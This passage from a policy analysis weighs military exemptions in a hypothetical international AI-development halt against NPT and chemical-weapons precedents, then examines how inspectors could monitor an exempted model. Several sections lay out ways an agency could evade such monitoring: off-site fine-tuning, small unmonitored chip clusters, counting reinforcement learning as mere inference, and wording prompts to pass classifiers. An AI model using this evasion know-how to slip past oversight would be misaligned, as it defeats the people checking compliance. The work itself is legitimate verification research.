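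Inspecting every facility that the United States and Britain offered was never practical, because there were as many as in all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, and covering them would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. The first American list, in 1980, had more than 200 facilities, from which the IAEA picked two power reactors and one fuel plant. According to *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), by 2009 the United States was offering two sites under this agreement, one with highly enriched uranium and one with weapons plutonium.

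The offers succeeded because they answered a commercial objection. An AI halt could well provoke the same objection if inspectors entered data centers in Seoul and Paris but not in Virginia. Opening American civilian data centers to inspectors would help answer it, but would not show what the NSA was doing with a halted model.

### The national security exclusion

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement drafted in 1997, gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places to look for undeclared activity. States can choose whether to accept it. All five nuclear-weapon states accepted it, but each changed the text.

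The United States kept the whole Model Additional Protocol but added an exclusion for activities with direct national security significance, along with the places and information connected to them. A contractor that would have to report such an activity notifies its program manager at the Pentagon, who assesses the security risk. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rule *National security exclusion*, past activities can qualify as well as current ones. The government may then invoke the exclusion on its own authority, and Uribe and colleagues note that it does not have to justify the decision to the IAEA or other states. Where civilian and secret work share a site, it can instead admit inspectors but control what they see. U.S. Code's *22 USC 8101* rules out any inspection or declaration of activities with direct national security significance, which leaves officials little room to allow more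 access.

Uribe and colleagues compared the five versions as they stood in 2009:

| State | What it reports | Extra inspection visits | Security clause they note |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the model text, minus exclusions | Yes, minus exclusions | Direct national security significance |
| United Kingdom | Mainly work for or with non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | None |
| France | Mainly work for or with non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | None |
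| Russia | Work for or with non-nuclear-weapon states | No | Security or "national interest" |
| China | Work for or with non-nuclear-weapon states | No | None |

The American version is the most open of the five, but its exclusion could in theory block the extra visits entirely. This does limited harm under the NPT because the treaty allows the United States to build nuclear weapons, so a warhead plant that inspectors never see is not a violation. The five can still break their promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons, which is why four of them report mainly on their dealings with those states.

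The same clause would do much more damage in an AI halt. An agency allowed to run a halted model would presumably still have to obey other limits, such as a ban on retraining it. If its government alone decided what inspectors could see, the clause would hide breaches of those limits as well as legitimate secrets.

### Submarine fuel and the AUKUS dispute

Non-nuclear-weapon states have a military exemption too. It resembles an AI carve-out more closely than the five states' privileges do, because it depends on what a state does with nuclear material. The NPT bans these states from having nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses of nuclear energy, such as powering submarines. Article III requires safeguards only in peaceful activities, so the drafters of the standard inspection agreement had to decide what happens when a navy takes uranium out of peaceful use.

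Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the procedure. The state first tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that the material will not go into weapons while safeguards do not apply. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Meanwhile, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use.

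The IAEA has to consent to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. Its consent does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity." The IAEA's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors, made up of selected member states, approve each arrangement. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) recounts that governments on the drafting committee objected that no state should be able to block a use the NPT permits. When Mayhew wrote, no state had made such an arrangement.

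In 2021 Australia announced AUKUS, a security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, through which it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, so a future Australian government could remove the fuel and have bomb material without building an enrichment plant. A month after the announcement, the head of the IAEA warned that AUKUS could set a precedent for other countries seeking such submarines, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021).

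China has repeatedly put the subject on the Board's agenda. InDepthNews reports that China, Russia and some Asia-Pacific states fear that the process will create a "loophole" in the treaty. Mayhew explains in a later article that opponents have mainly asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement for all such submarine programs. The three partners prefer confidential talks between Australia and the IAEA. Britain spoke for all three in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It called China's agenda item politically motivated and said the suggestion that the Board would be bypassed was "categorically false." The finished arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action," which doesn't settle whether the Board could reject it.

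There was still no arrangement to send. In *Agenda item 11*, a June 2026 statement from its Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, Australia promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that no declared material had been diverted at any stage of a submarine's life. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, sees confirming this as the central difficulty, because the fuel sits inside a classified vessel.

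Other states are following. On May 26, 2026, South Korea published a plan to build its own nuclear-powered submarines, the first to launch in the mid-2030s, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026). They would run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for immediate use in weapons. But if South Korea enriched the fuel itself, it could use the same technology to make weapons-grade uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*. By September, South Korea had submitted declarations to the IAEA and was in talks about an arrangement of its own, Financial News (2026) reported.

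This looks like the precedent the IAEA's chief had warned about, but AUKUS is probably only part of the reason. South Korea had long wanted such submarines to counter North Korea's submarines and missiles. Just Security notes that the United States had tried to limit naval reactors in non-nuclear-weapon states. It may have found it harder to refuse another ally after agreeing to help Australia.

Paragraph 14 shows the risk of drafting an AI exemption by purpose and leaving the details for later. It left them to be settled with each state, and nobody needed them for half a century. Governments are now arguing over the details with particular countries' submarines in mind, and each can guess which countries a strict rule would hurt.

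### The record since 1970

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, relying on Article X, which allows a state to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize that withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

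Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation. That is probably right, but nobody knows how many states would have built nuclear weapons without it. The weapons are expensive, which may also have deterred some states, and the United States put heavy pressure on several governments that considered building them.

Much of the discontent concerns Article VI. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. Its first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026, with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The members adopted the declaration by consensus, but the nuclear powers remain outside the treaty (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances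 victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). The prohibition treaty hasn't led many states to leave the NPT, and its supporters generally belong to both.

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They last adopted one in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

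The 2026 conference, which ended on May 22, was the third in a row to fail. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, did not put the final draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Russia, China and Iran blocked even improvements to the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

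The five states had meanwhile worked together to weaken the draft's section on disarmament. The draft called for "constructive dialogue" between them but did not commit them to resume negotiations urgently. Members would have held structured discussions of the five states' own progress reports at the next conference, in 2031, but this modest gain was lost with the document.

### Did the unequal terms cause the discontent?

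The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 2013 that a dispute about fairness underlay the treaty's more visible troubles. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of the last day of the 2026 review conference in New York, says that clashes over the Middle East and Ukraine at earlier conferences hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, accuses the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty of using "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" in 2026 to keep concrete steps toward disarmament out of the text. Kimball's organization campaigns for such steps, but six states, including Ireland, Brazil and Egypt, also complained that the five had shown less flexibility than many states without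 nuclear weapons.

Chatham House calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the 2026 conference's failure, though it thinks the conference might have failed for another reason anyway. The two explanations overlap. Iran objected that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a state that had renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States and others pointed to the IAEA Board's finding that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement.

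At these conferences, the United States blocked the first document, Russia blocked the second, and the third failed mainly because the United States and Iran would not yield. The disappointed majority had good reason to resent the exemption but seems to have been willing to accept a weak text, while states that benefit from the exemption refused to compromise on other matters. Unequal terms therefore explain the complaints better than they explain the deadlock.

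Complaints that the treaty is unfair explain little about which states built the bomb. India fits the fairness argument best. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, attacked the treaty in 1998 as "nuclear apartheid." But India had also lost a war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. Pakistan feared India, and Israel and North Korea feared for their survival. All four would have had reasons to want nuclear weapons even if the treaty had treated every state equally. In a 2016 statistical study, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found no sign that the size of the American arsenal affected whether other states sought the bomb. The study measured warheads, not perceptions of fairness, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of exempting some states.

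Alliances help explain why some states don't build nuclear weapons. South Korea has the industry to build a bomb and a hostile nuclear-armed neighbor. Its government says that deterrence alongside the United States serves it better, and that going nuclear would "trigger a chain reaction of proliferation in the region," according to CAPS (2026), an Indian air power institute. The Forge, an Australian defense publication, warns that this restraint depends on incentives and security, and that South Korea could one day leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the route North Korea used. States protected by American nuclear weapons have less reason to object to America being allowed them, which may be why no NATO member has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

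The exemption seems to have cost the NPT goodwill, and perhaps some ability to tighten its rules, but very few members.

### How much of this applies to an AI halt?

The NPT exempts particular states, while an AI treaty would more likely exempt the army and intelligence service of every member. This is fairer on paper, since Kenya's army would have the same rights as the Pentagon, but Kenya would probably have no halted model to run. The inequality would come from who held the model's weights on the day of the halt, and it could cause the same resentment as the NPT's cutoff date even if the treaty never named the privileged states.

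An AI carve-out would also permit use, whereas the NPT's exemption mostly concerns possession. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The weapons are meant to deter without being fired, so other states can live beside them for decades without being attacked. A halted model is useless in storage, so an agency would want to run it every day, possibly against other members' networks, and each use would risk an accident or a diplomatic crisis. States' long acceptance of nuclear arsenals is therefore weak evidence that they would tolerate such frequent use. The submarine exemption is a better comparison because it covers a continuing military use, but no state has completed an arrangement under it.

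The most important difference between the NPT and an AI halt is which states have to stop. The NPT required little of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states because it was meant mainly to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Exempting them was a concession needed to get the treaty, which still achieved much of its purpose. An AI halt would have to bind the leading states above all, because their companies train the most dangerous models. Exempting those states' agencies would weaken the halt in the places where restraint is most needed.

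This objection is weaker if the halt is mainly meant to keep a hacking model away from criminals. The danger then comes from the model spreading, as it did with nuclear weapons, so leaving it with a few governments makes more sense. The leading states would also give up more than the five nuclear-weapon states did under the treaty, because their companies would lose the right to sell the model and to train its successor.

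Even that version of the bargain would be fragile for AI because models can be copied. Making bomb fuel takes large plants, and a state that gives away a warhead has one fewer. If a spy copies a model's weights, the spy's government gains the whole capability and the original owner may not notice. A promise not to transfer the weapon, like the one in Article I, could therefore fail without anyone deciding to break it. An AI treaty would need to address how many agencies held copies as well as how many states it exempted.

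The NPT also gave the states it barred from having nuclear weapons something they wanted, and allies protected many of them. Exempt agencies could offer a similar benefit by using a halted model to find flaws in other countries' hospitals and power grids and reporting them for repair. The failure of Article V is a reason to specify this service in detail and make someone responsible for providing it.

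Finke argues that fear of nuclear war also led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as costly or intrusive, and assumes that the signatories of an AI agreement would see AI as comparably dangerous. If they were less afraid, they might refuse unequal terms like those most states accepted in the NPT.

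## Can other states check how an exempted model is used?

A government that lets a rival's intelligence agency keep a halted model could confirm very little today about whether the agency stays within its permission. Inspectors could probably establish what happens inside a declared data center if the agency cooperated and engineers built the necessary equipment, which does not yet exist. They would still struggle to rule out training somewhere else or to judge what the agency does with the model's answers.

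### Three claims, each harder to check

Suppose an agreement lets the agency run a halted model in one data center to defend networks and analyze intelligence, but forbids it to change the weights. An inspector can most easily confirm that the declared chips are running the halted model and nothing else, because those chips are all in one building. The inspector can count the chips, meter their electricity and compare some of the model's answers with those of a reference copy.

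Inspectors would find it harder to establish that nobody is training the model further, because they would have to account for every chip the state controls. A trillion weights fit on a portable drive, so the agency could follow the rules at the declared site and fine-tune a copy of the model elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the policy research organization RAND, point out that a cheating state will exploit whichever check is weakest. Inspectors therefore have to check the state's declarations, look for undeclared work in known data centers, and search for undeclared data centers.

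The hardest part of checking is confirming that the model performs only permitted tasks. A data center's power use and traffic may look much the same whether the model is repairing a router's software or planning an attack on it. An inspector would need to examine the prompts and answers, which are what the agency most wants to hide, and might still not learn what the agency did with the answers.

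### What the monitoring methods reveal and expose

Article VII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues commits states to continuous on-site verification of how their declared chips are used. It lists possible methods, including inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and various measurements, and leaves the choice to the agreement's technical body. Baker and colleagues examine most of these methods in detail.

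Electricity meters are among the least intrusive ways to check. Sensors on chips or server racks would record power use, and inspectors would compare the total with what the declared work should need. The comparison is rough because a job may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's capacity. The meters would not record what the agency's analysts type, but they would show when the agency is busy, and a foreign government might learn to recognize the surge that comes before an operation.

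Network taps reveal far more. A tap copies some of the data passing between servers so that inspectors can check whether it fits the declared work. Storing all the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds at each tap, so the taps would have to take samples. Inspectors also couldn't check encrypted traffic unless the agency shared its key. On a classified site, the samples could contain intercepted messages, the names of targets and parts of the model's weights.

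Baker and colleagues propose analyzing such material in a "trusted cluster." The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state controls the room, supervises the operators and lets nothing out except a short result, such as pass or fail. Both sides would also need to trust the taps. The agency would want to take some of them apart to look for spying equipment, and the inspectors would want proof that the agency hadn't tampered with the rest.

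A newer paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes monitoring the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world instead of tapping individual chips and servers. An agency might find this easier to accept. But the method only helps to establish what a cluster did, and the paper does not address whether the declared work was allowed.

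Limits on the speed of links between chips make training impractical rather than detecting it. With 2025 algorithms, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables can run a model but cannot train one at scale. Inspectors could check and seal the cables without seeing any prompts, which probably makes this the best method for a classified site. The method works only as long as training needs fast links. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency.

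The MIRI draft also has operators declare what their chips did, and inspectors rerun some of that work. For inference, the inspectors would take a random sample of the agency's prompts, run them through the approved weights on a trusted cluster and compare the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but engineers can remove the variation by recording the random numbers, keeping prompts in the same batches and using whole-number arithmetic. A match is good evidence that the agency used the original weights for that job, since fine-tuning would usually change some answers. It doesn't show that the agency declared every job, so the inspectors would still need the power readings to account for the rest of the chips' time.

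Reruns require the agency to keep its prompts, which may include the intercepts themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agency could hold the logs itself, delete them after a few days or store only a random sample. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a model, so expense is no objection. Secrecy is a much stronger objection, because a record of an intelligence service's questions would be valuable to any spy.

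Inspectors could also talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspecting side secures, so that a whistleblower's visit does not stand out. This works best when a violation requires hundreds of people. A small team of vetted intelligence officers, who have sworn to keep secrets and may believe in the mission, is much less likely to leak.

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

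Under Article VII, paragraph 5 of the MIRI draft, the technical body would adapt its checks to each site, depending on how likely the site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. At a sensitive site, devices might replace some visits by foreign inspectors, and security would be tighter during the remaining visits. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that some of their data centers have nothing to do with AI. Even there, the technical body would have to verify that nobody was doing dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal checks might hurt the agreement if they are "viewed as unfair."

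The lighter checks also depend on remote monitoring technology that, according to the draft's commentary, probably has security holes that chip owners could exploit. Until better technology exists, the commentary concludes, inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or operators would have to switch the chips off. Paragraph 5 would therefore replace people with devices before the devices are reliable, at sites whose owners may include some of the world's best hackers. Baker and colleagues also doubt the security features inside today's chips, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type.

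Under paragraph 3, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or monitoring devices check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, an enforcement study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably keep its own agency's data center running.

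### A thousand chips in an unmonitored building

The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside the monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a training run needs approval. They would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the draft bans all training. For models that existed before the agreement, including a halted one, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

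A military site that inspectors could not enter might hold many more chips. With 1,000 H100s, the time to reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would be

7.3 days × (16 ÷ 1,000) × 10 ≈ 1.2 days.

| Limit in the draft | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips at a fifth of that efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: approval needed | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on post-training | 73 days | 1.2 days | 6 days |
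| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on all training | 2 years | 12 days | 58 days |

The draft's figure for 16 chips assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a fast format with low precision, and chips running at half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues call this realistic but optimistic. Scaling the figure up to 1,000 chips also assumes that fast links join all the chips, that they work on nothing else, and that they lose no efficiency by working together. The last column assumes the chips run at only a tenth of peak speed. Even then, the agency would pass the post-training limit within a week.

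As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so 10²³ FLOP is enough to fine-tune a model of a trillion weights on about 17 billion tokens, which is a lot of classified text. Passing the limit would not in itself make the model more dangerous, since FLOP are only a rough proxy for ability and Scher and colleagues set their limits cautiously. But an agency that could pass it in a day or two could do so repeatedly.

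Under Article X of the draft, a state that suspects a violation at a site may request a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both approve the request, and the inspected state then has 24 hours to grant access. A run of 1.2 days could easily finish while the two governments were still discussing the request, and if the site belonged to one of them, that government could refuse approval.

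Other states might not know that the site existed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips would draw about 1 megawatt, and Scher and colleagues also think it is unclear whether states could find a site of this size. The chips would cost about $31 million at the draft's prices, which is not much for a defense ministry. Other governments would probably not notice that 1,000 chips were missing from the world's stock. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, puts that stock at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace only 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.

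An army doesn't need to hide the building if it can keep inspectors out. It could also do the training inside a much larger monitored site. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error in the inspectors' measurements would equal the output of 1,000 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and a 12-day run on 1,000 chips is well below that scale. They warn that smaller jobs could go undetected within the margins of error.

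### When using a model becomes training it

Reinforcement learning makes the ban on further training even harder to check. The model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is ordinary inference. An agency allowed to search its own networks for flaws would produce such attempts every day, and it could score them reliably by checking whether each reported flaw is real. It could save the successful attempts and train the model on them later in a short run somewhere else. An inspector would see only permitted use until that run began.

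The way the attempts are counted can decide whether a run needs approval. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and the agency keeps one attempt in ten, until it has a billion tokens of successful work. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, a third of the figure for training. The two stages then come to

generating 10 billion tokens: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²² FLOP

training on 1 billion tokens: 6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

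The total is above the draft's approval threshold, but the training alone is below it. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, but it is unclear whether the generated attempts count. An agency could argue that attempts from months of permitted work were not part of any training run. If negotiators decided that the attempts did count, the agency's ordinary use of the model would start to count toward the limit.

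The technical checks are also weaker here. Baker and colleagues discuss using a data center's power use and other broad measurements to classify its work as training or inference. They find this too coarse for most rules, especially as developers generate more of their training data by inference. Inspectors who rerun training to check it would insist on a random data order, because a cheating state could otherwise arrange the data to produce weights it had chosen beforehand. In reinforcement learning, however, the model may produce its data as it learns, which leaves no finished dataset to shuffle. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to check how the state generated the data instead.

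Agencies have a strong reason to want further training. In 2026 the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data, and by that autumn it was introducing frontier models tuned for military use. This broke no agreement because no halt was in force. Under the MIRI draft, the classified data used in any such run above 10²² FLOP would be open to supervised review by international staff.

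Training the model on classified data would also make its new weights secret, because a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text. The agency would then have another reason to refuse reruns, since inspectors would need those weights. If negotiators want other states to be able to check an exempted model, they should probably require the agency to use the version that existed on the day of the halt. The agency could still put classified documents into its prompts.

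### Judging the tasks

AI companies already scan customers' prompts for signs that someone is trying to build a biological weapon. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a similar method for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. Automated classifiers would examine all of a model's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. Inspectors could in principle use the same method to look for forbidden military tasks.

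A serious difficulty, according to the paper, is that inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every cluster able to run the model. The MIRI draft's limits fall short of that, since they leave a set of sixteen H100s unmonitored. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, so an agency could use them to run a copy of a very large model, slowly.

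Even at a fully monitored site, the agency and the inspectors would have to agree on a classifier to check for violations. If the agency knew exactly how the classifier worked, it could word its requests to avoid detection, but without that knowledge it could not be sure that the classifier checked only for violations. A trusted cluster would help by showing the inspectors only a pass or fail result. But a "fail" would still be valuable intelligence, because a rival would learn from it that the agency had been preparing an attack.

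A classifier also processes only the request and the answer. Neither it nor any other monitoring of the data center can show whether the agency goes on to repair a flaw or exploit it. Other states could look for evidence elsewhere, for instance by checking whether the agency reports the flaws it finds to the manufacturers, but they would not know how many it had withheld.

### What five years of work might change

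Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful about verification. They find that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect this to hold even if armies and intelligence agencies use AI for their most secret work and a treaty has to regulate that work in detail. Inspectors of an exempted model would face similar conditions.

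Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which states would build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in their data centers. They would also create a data center, verified by both sides, that could run checks on secret material without revealing it. Neither step depends on a speculative breakthrough, but both would take a lot of money and engineering. The funding that Baker and colleagues list is small by comparison: $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected from a program announced in 2025. Precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of them.

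If a halt began before that work was finished, inspectors would have to rely mainly on visits, sealed cables, power meters and their own governments' spies. These could provide reasonable evidence about a large declared site, but they could not show that an agency had kept a small copy of the model unchanged or had used the model only for defense.

Harack and colleagues are also less optimistic about weapons. They rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable now and only somewhat more verifiable after five years, partly because the weapons move around and partly because no army wants a rival to examine them. If an agency moved a halted model from its data center to servers on a warship, most of these methods would no longer work on it.

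## Do military exemptions weaken other states' commitment?

Military exemptions have weakened several arms control treaties without driving many states out of them. Governments have copied exemptions, suspected one another of hiding weapons work behind them, and moved activity into the areas they exempt. But refusing an exemption can keep a major power out of the treaty. This evidence comes from treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear tests and landmines. The evidence from AI is indirect because no international halt exists. It consists mainly of Chinese reactions to American military AI and the results of US-China talks in 2026.

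### Imitation: refusing chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member. Its strongest check is the challenge inspection, which lets a member that suspects another of cheating ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any site on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada explains in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the inspected state has no right to refuse, though it gets up to five days to prepare and may cover sensitive equipment.

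In 1998 Congress passed legislation on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security. The same legislation bars inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis and reduces the number of American plants that must declare their work. According to *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's 1999 review of the convention's first two years, companies need to report certain mixtures only if the listed chemical makes up at least 80 percent, although governments had informally settled on 30 percent.

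Supporters of the convention had warned of this danger. While Congress was still considering the exemptions, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, predicted that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes." Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, argued that claiming a power nobody planned to use would only encourage others to claim it. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported the same fear among the treaty's advocates.

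India adopted a similar power within two years. Section 4 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000) lets the government deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the visit contrary to India's national security or "economic interests." The Indian power covers fewer sites than the American one but also allows refusal on economic grounds. Pakistan (2000) issued a milder ordinance seven weeks later. It requires the official who authorizes inspections to make sure that nobody abuses the convention to the detriment of Pakistan's security and economic interests. The ordinance contains no express power to refuse an inspection, though an official determined to refuse one could probably interpret it as allowing that.

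The evidence is weaker for other countries. Tucker's April 2001 assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Russia as well as India had "initiated steps to duplicate" the American exemptions, but it does not name a Russian law. Smithson reports that two countries had told the head of the OPCW by 1999 that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad, but does not identify them. American conduct during inspections spread too. After US officials limited how many munitions inspectors could tag and sample, Russia and South Korea did the same and justified it in almost the same words.

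None of this proves that the American law caused the Indian one. India had its own objections to challenge inspections, which it compared to entering another person's house, and it might have claimed a right of refusal anyway. The American law probably mattered most because it made it hard for the United States to object to a power it had given its own president. In 2003, when the United States accused Iran of stockpiling chemical agents, Iran replied that the Americans were violating the convention themselves, partly through their legislation. In Asada's view, the United States would violate the convention only if it actually turned inspectors away, not merely by having the law.

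No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first eight years, so the United States never had to refuse one in that time. Asada thinks the exemption may have contributed to the lack of requests. If the United States challenged Iran, Iran could respond by challenging the United States, and a president who then refused would put the country in breach. Members had other reasons for caution, such as protecting intelligence sources and the risk that a fruitless search would make a guilty state look innocent. Still, the exemption may have made the United States more reluctant to request challenge inspections, the treaty's best tool against other states.

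States reacted more sharply when American behavior burdened them. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, so European companies underwent most of the early industry inspections. Tucker writes that in 1999 the European states refused to accept more inspections until the United States complied. The United States submitted its declaration in May 2000.

Imitation by other states weakened one kind of inspection used to catch cheats, but the ban survived and most of the treaty still works. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, the last declared stockpile that any member still had to destroy. Routine inspections of industry continue, and in March 2026 India (2026) told the OPCW that it wanted them to. An AI halt would depend more heavily on the kind of inspection that was weakened, because a copied model is much easier to hide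 than a chemical arsenal. If Congress let the president keep foreign inspectors out of an NSA data center, China could adopt the same rule within weeks.

### Why exempt activity breeds suspicion

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the underlying problem in 1978, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. What one state does to make itself safer often makes others less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them may end up worse off even if nobody wanted a conflict. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With a halted model that finds software flaws, defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart, because finding flaws is the first step in both repairing a network and breaking into one.

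Inspectors could in principle settle the doubt, but states rarely let them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have explained why, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their work to AI. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to be sure that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal vulnerabilities that the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much about everything else.

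Whether such a level exists depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely it is integrated into other military and economic activity. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them without revealing much more. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two, because their size and power use make them visible but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and a weapons program.

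A military exemption allows work that closely resembles the banned work, and it puts that work in facilities whose owners are least willing to admit inspectors. Better monitoring doesn't necessarily help. Daley points out that an analyst who can detect a banned training run from power and network data can also use that data to infer, for example, how quickly a country could mobilize its chips for a crisis. The inspected state may therefore offer less data as its rival's analysis improves.

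### How much a sighting proves

A hypothetical example shows how the exemption affects evidence of cheating. Suppose a halt requires every government to stop using a certain model, and a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular state is cheating. The rival's satellites then detect heavy activity at one of that state's military data centers. Such activity would appear 80 percent of the time if the state were cheating, and 5 percent of the time if it were honest, because the chips were being used for something else.

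Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, divides the chance of seeing the activity from a cheat by the total chance of seeing it at all:

(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 80 percent.

One sighting turns a mild suspicion into a strong case for confronting the state. Now suppose that the halt exempts military agencies, which may run the model but not train it further. An honest state's data center will usually be busy, say in 70 percent of cases. A cheat no longer needs to hide, so its figure rises to 90 percent. The same sighting gives

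(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 24 percent.

The rival has learned almost nothing, because most of the states that produce this signal are now honest.

| | Suspicion after seeing activity | Suspicion after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
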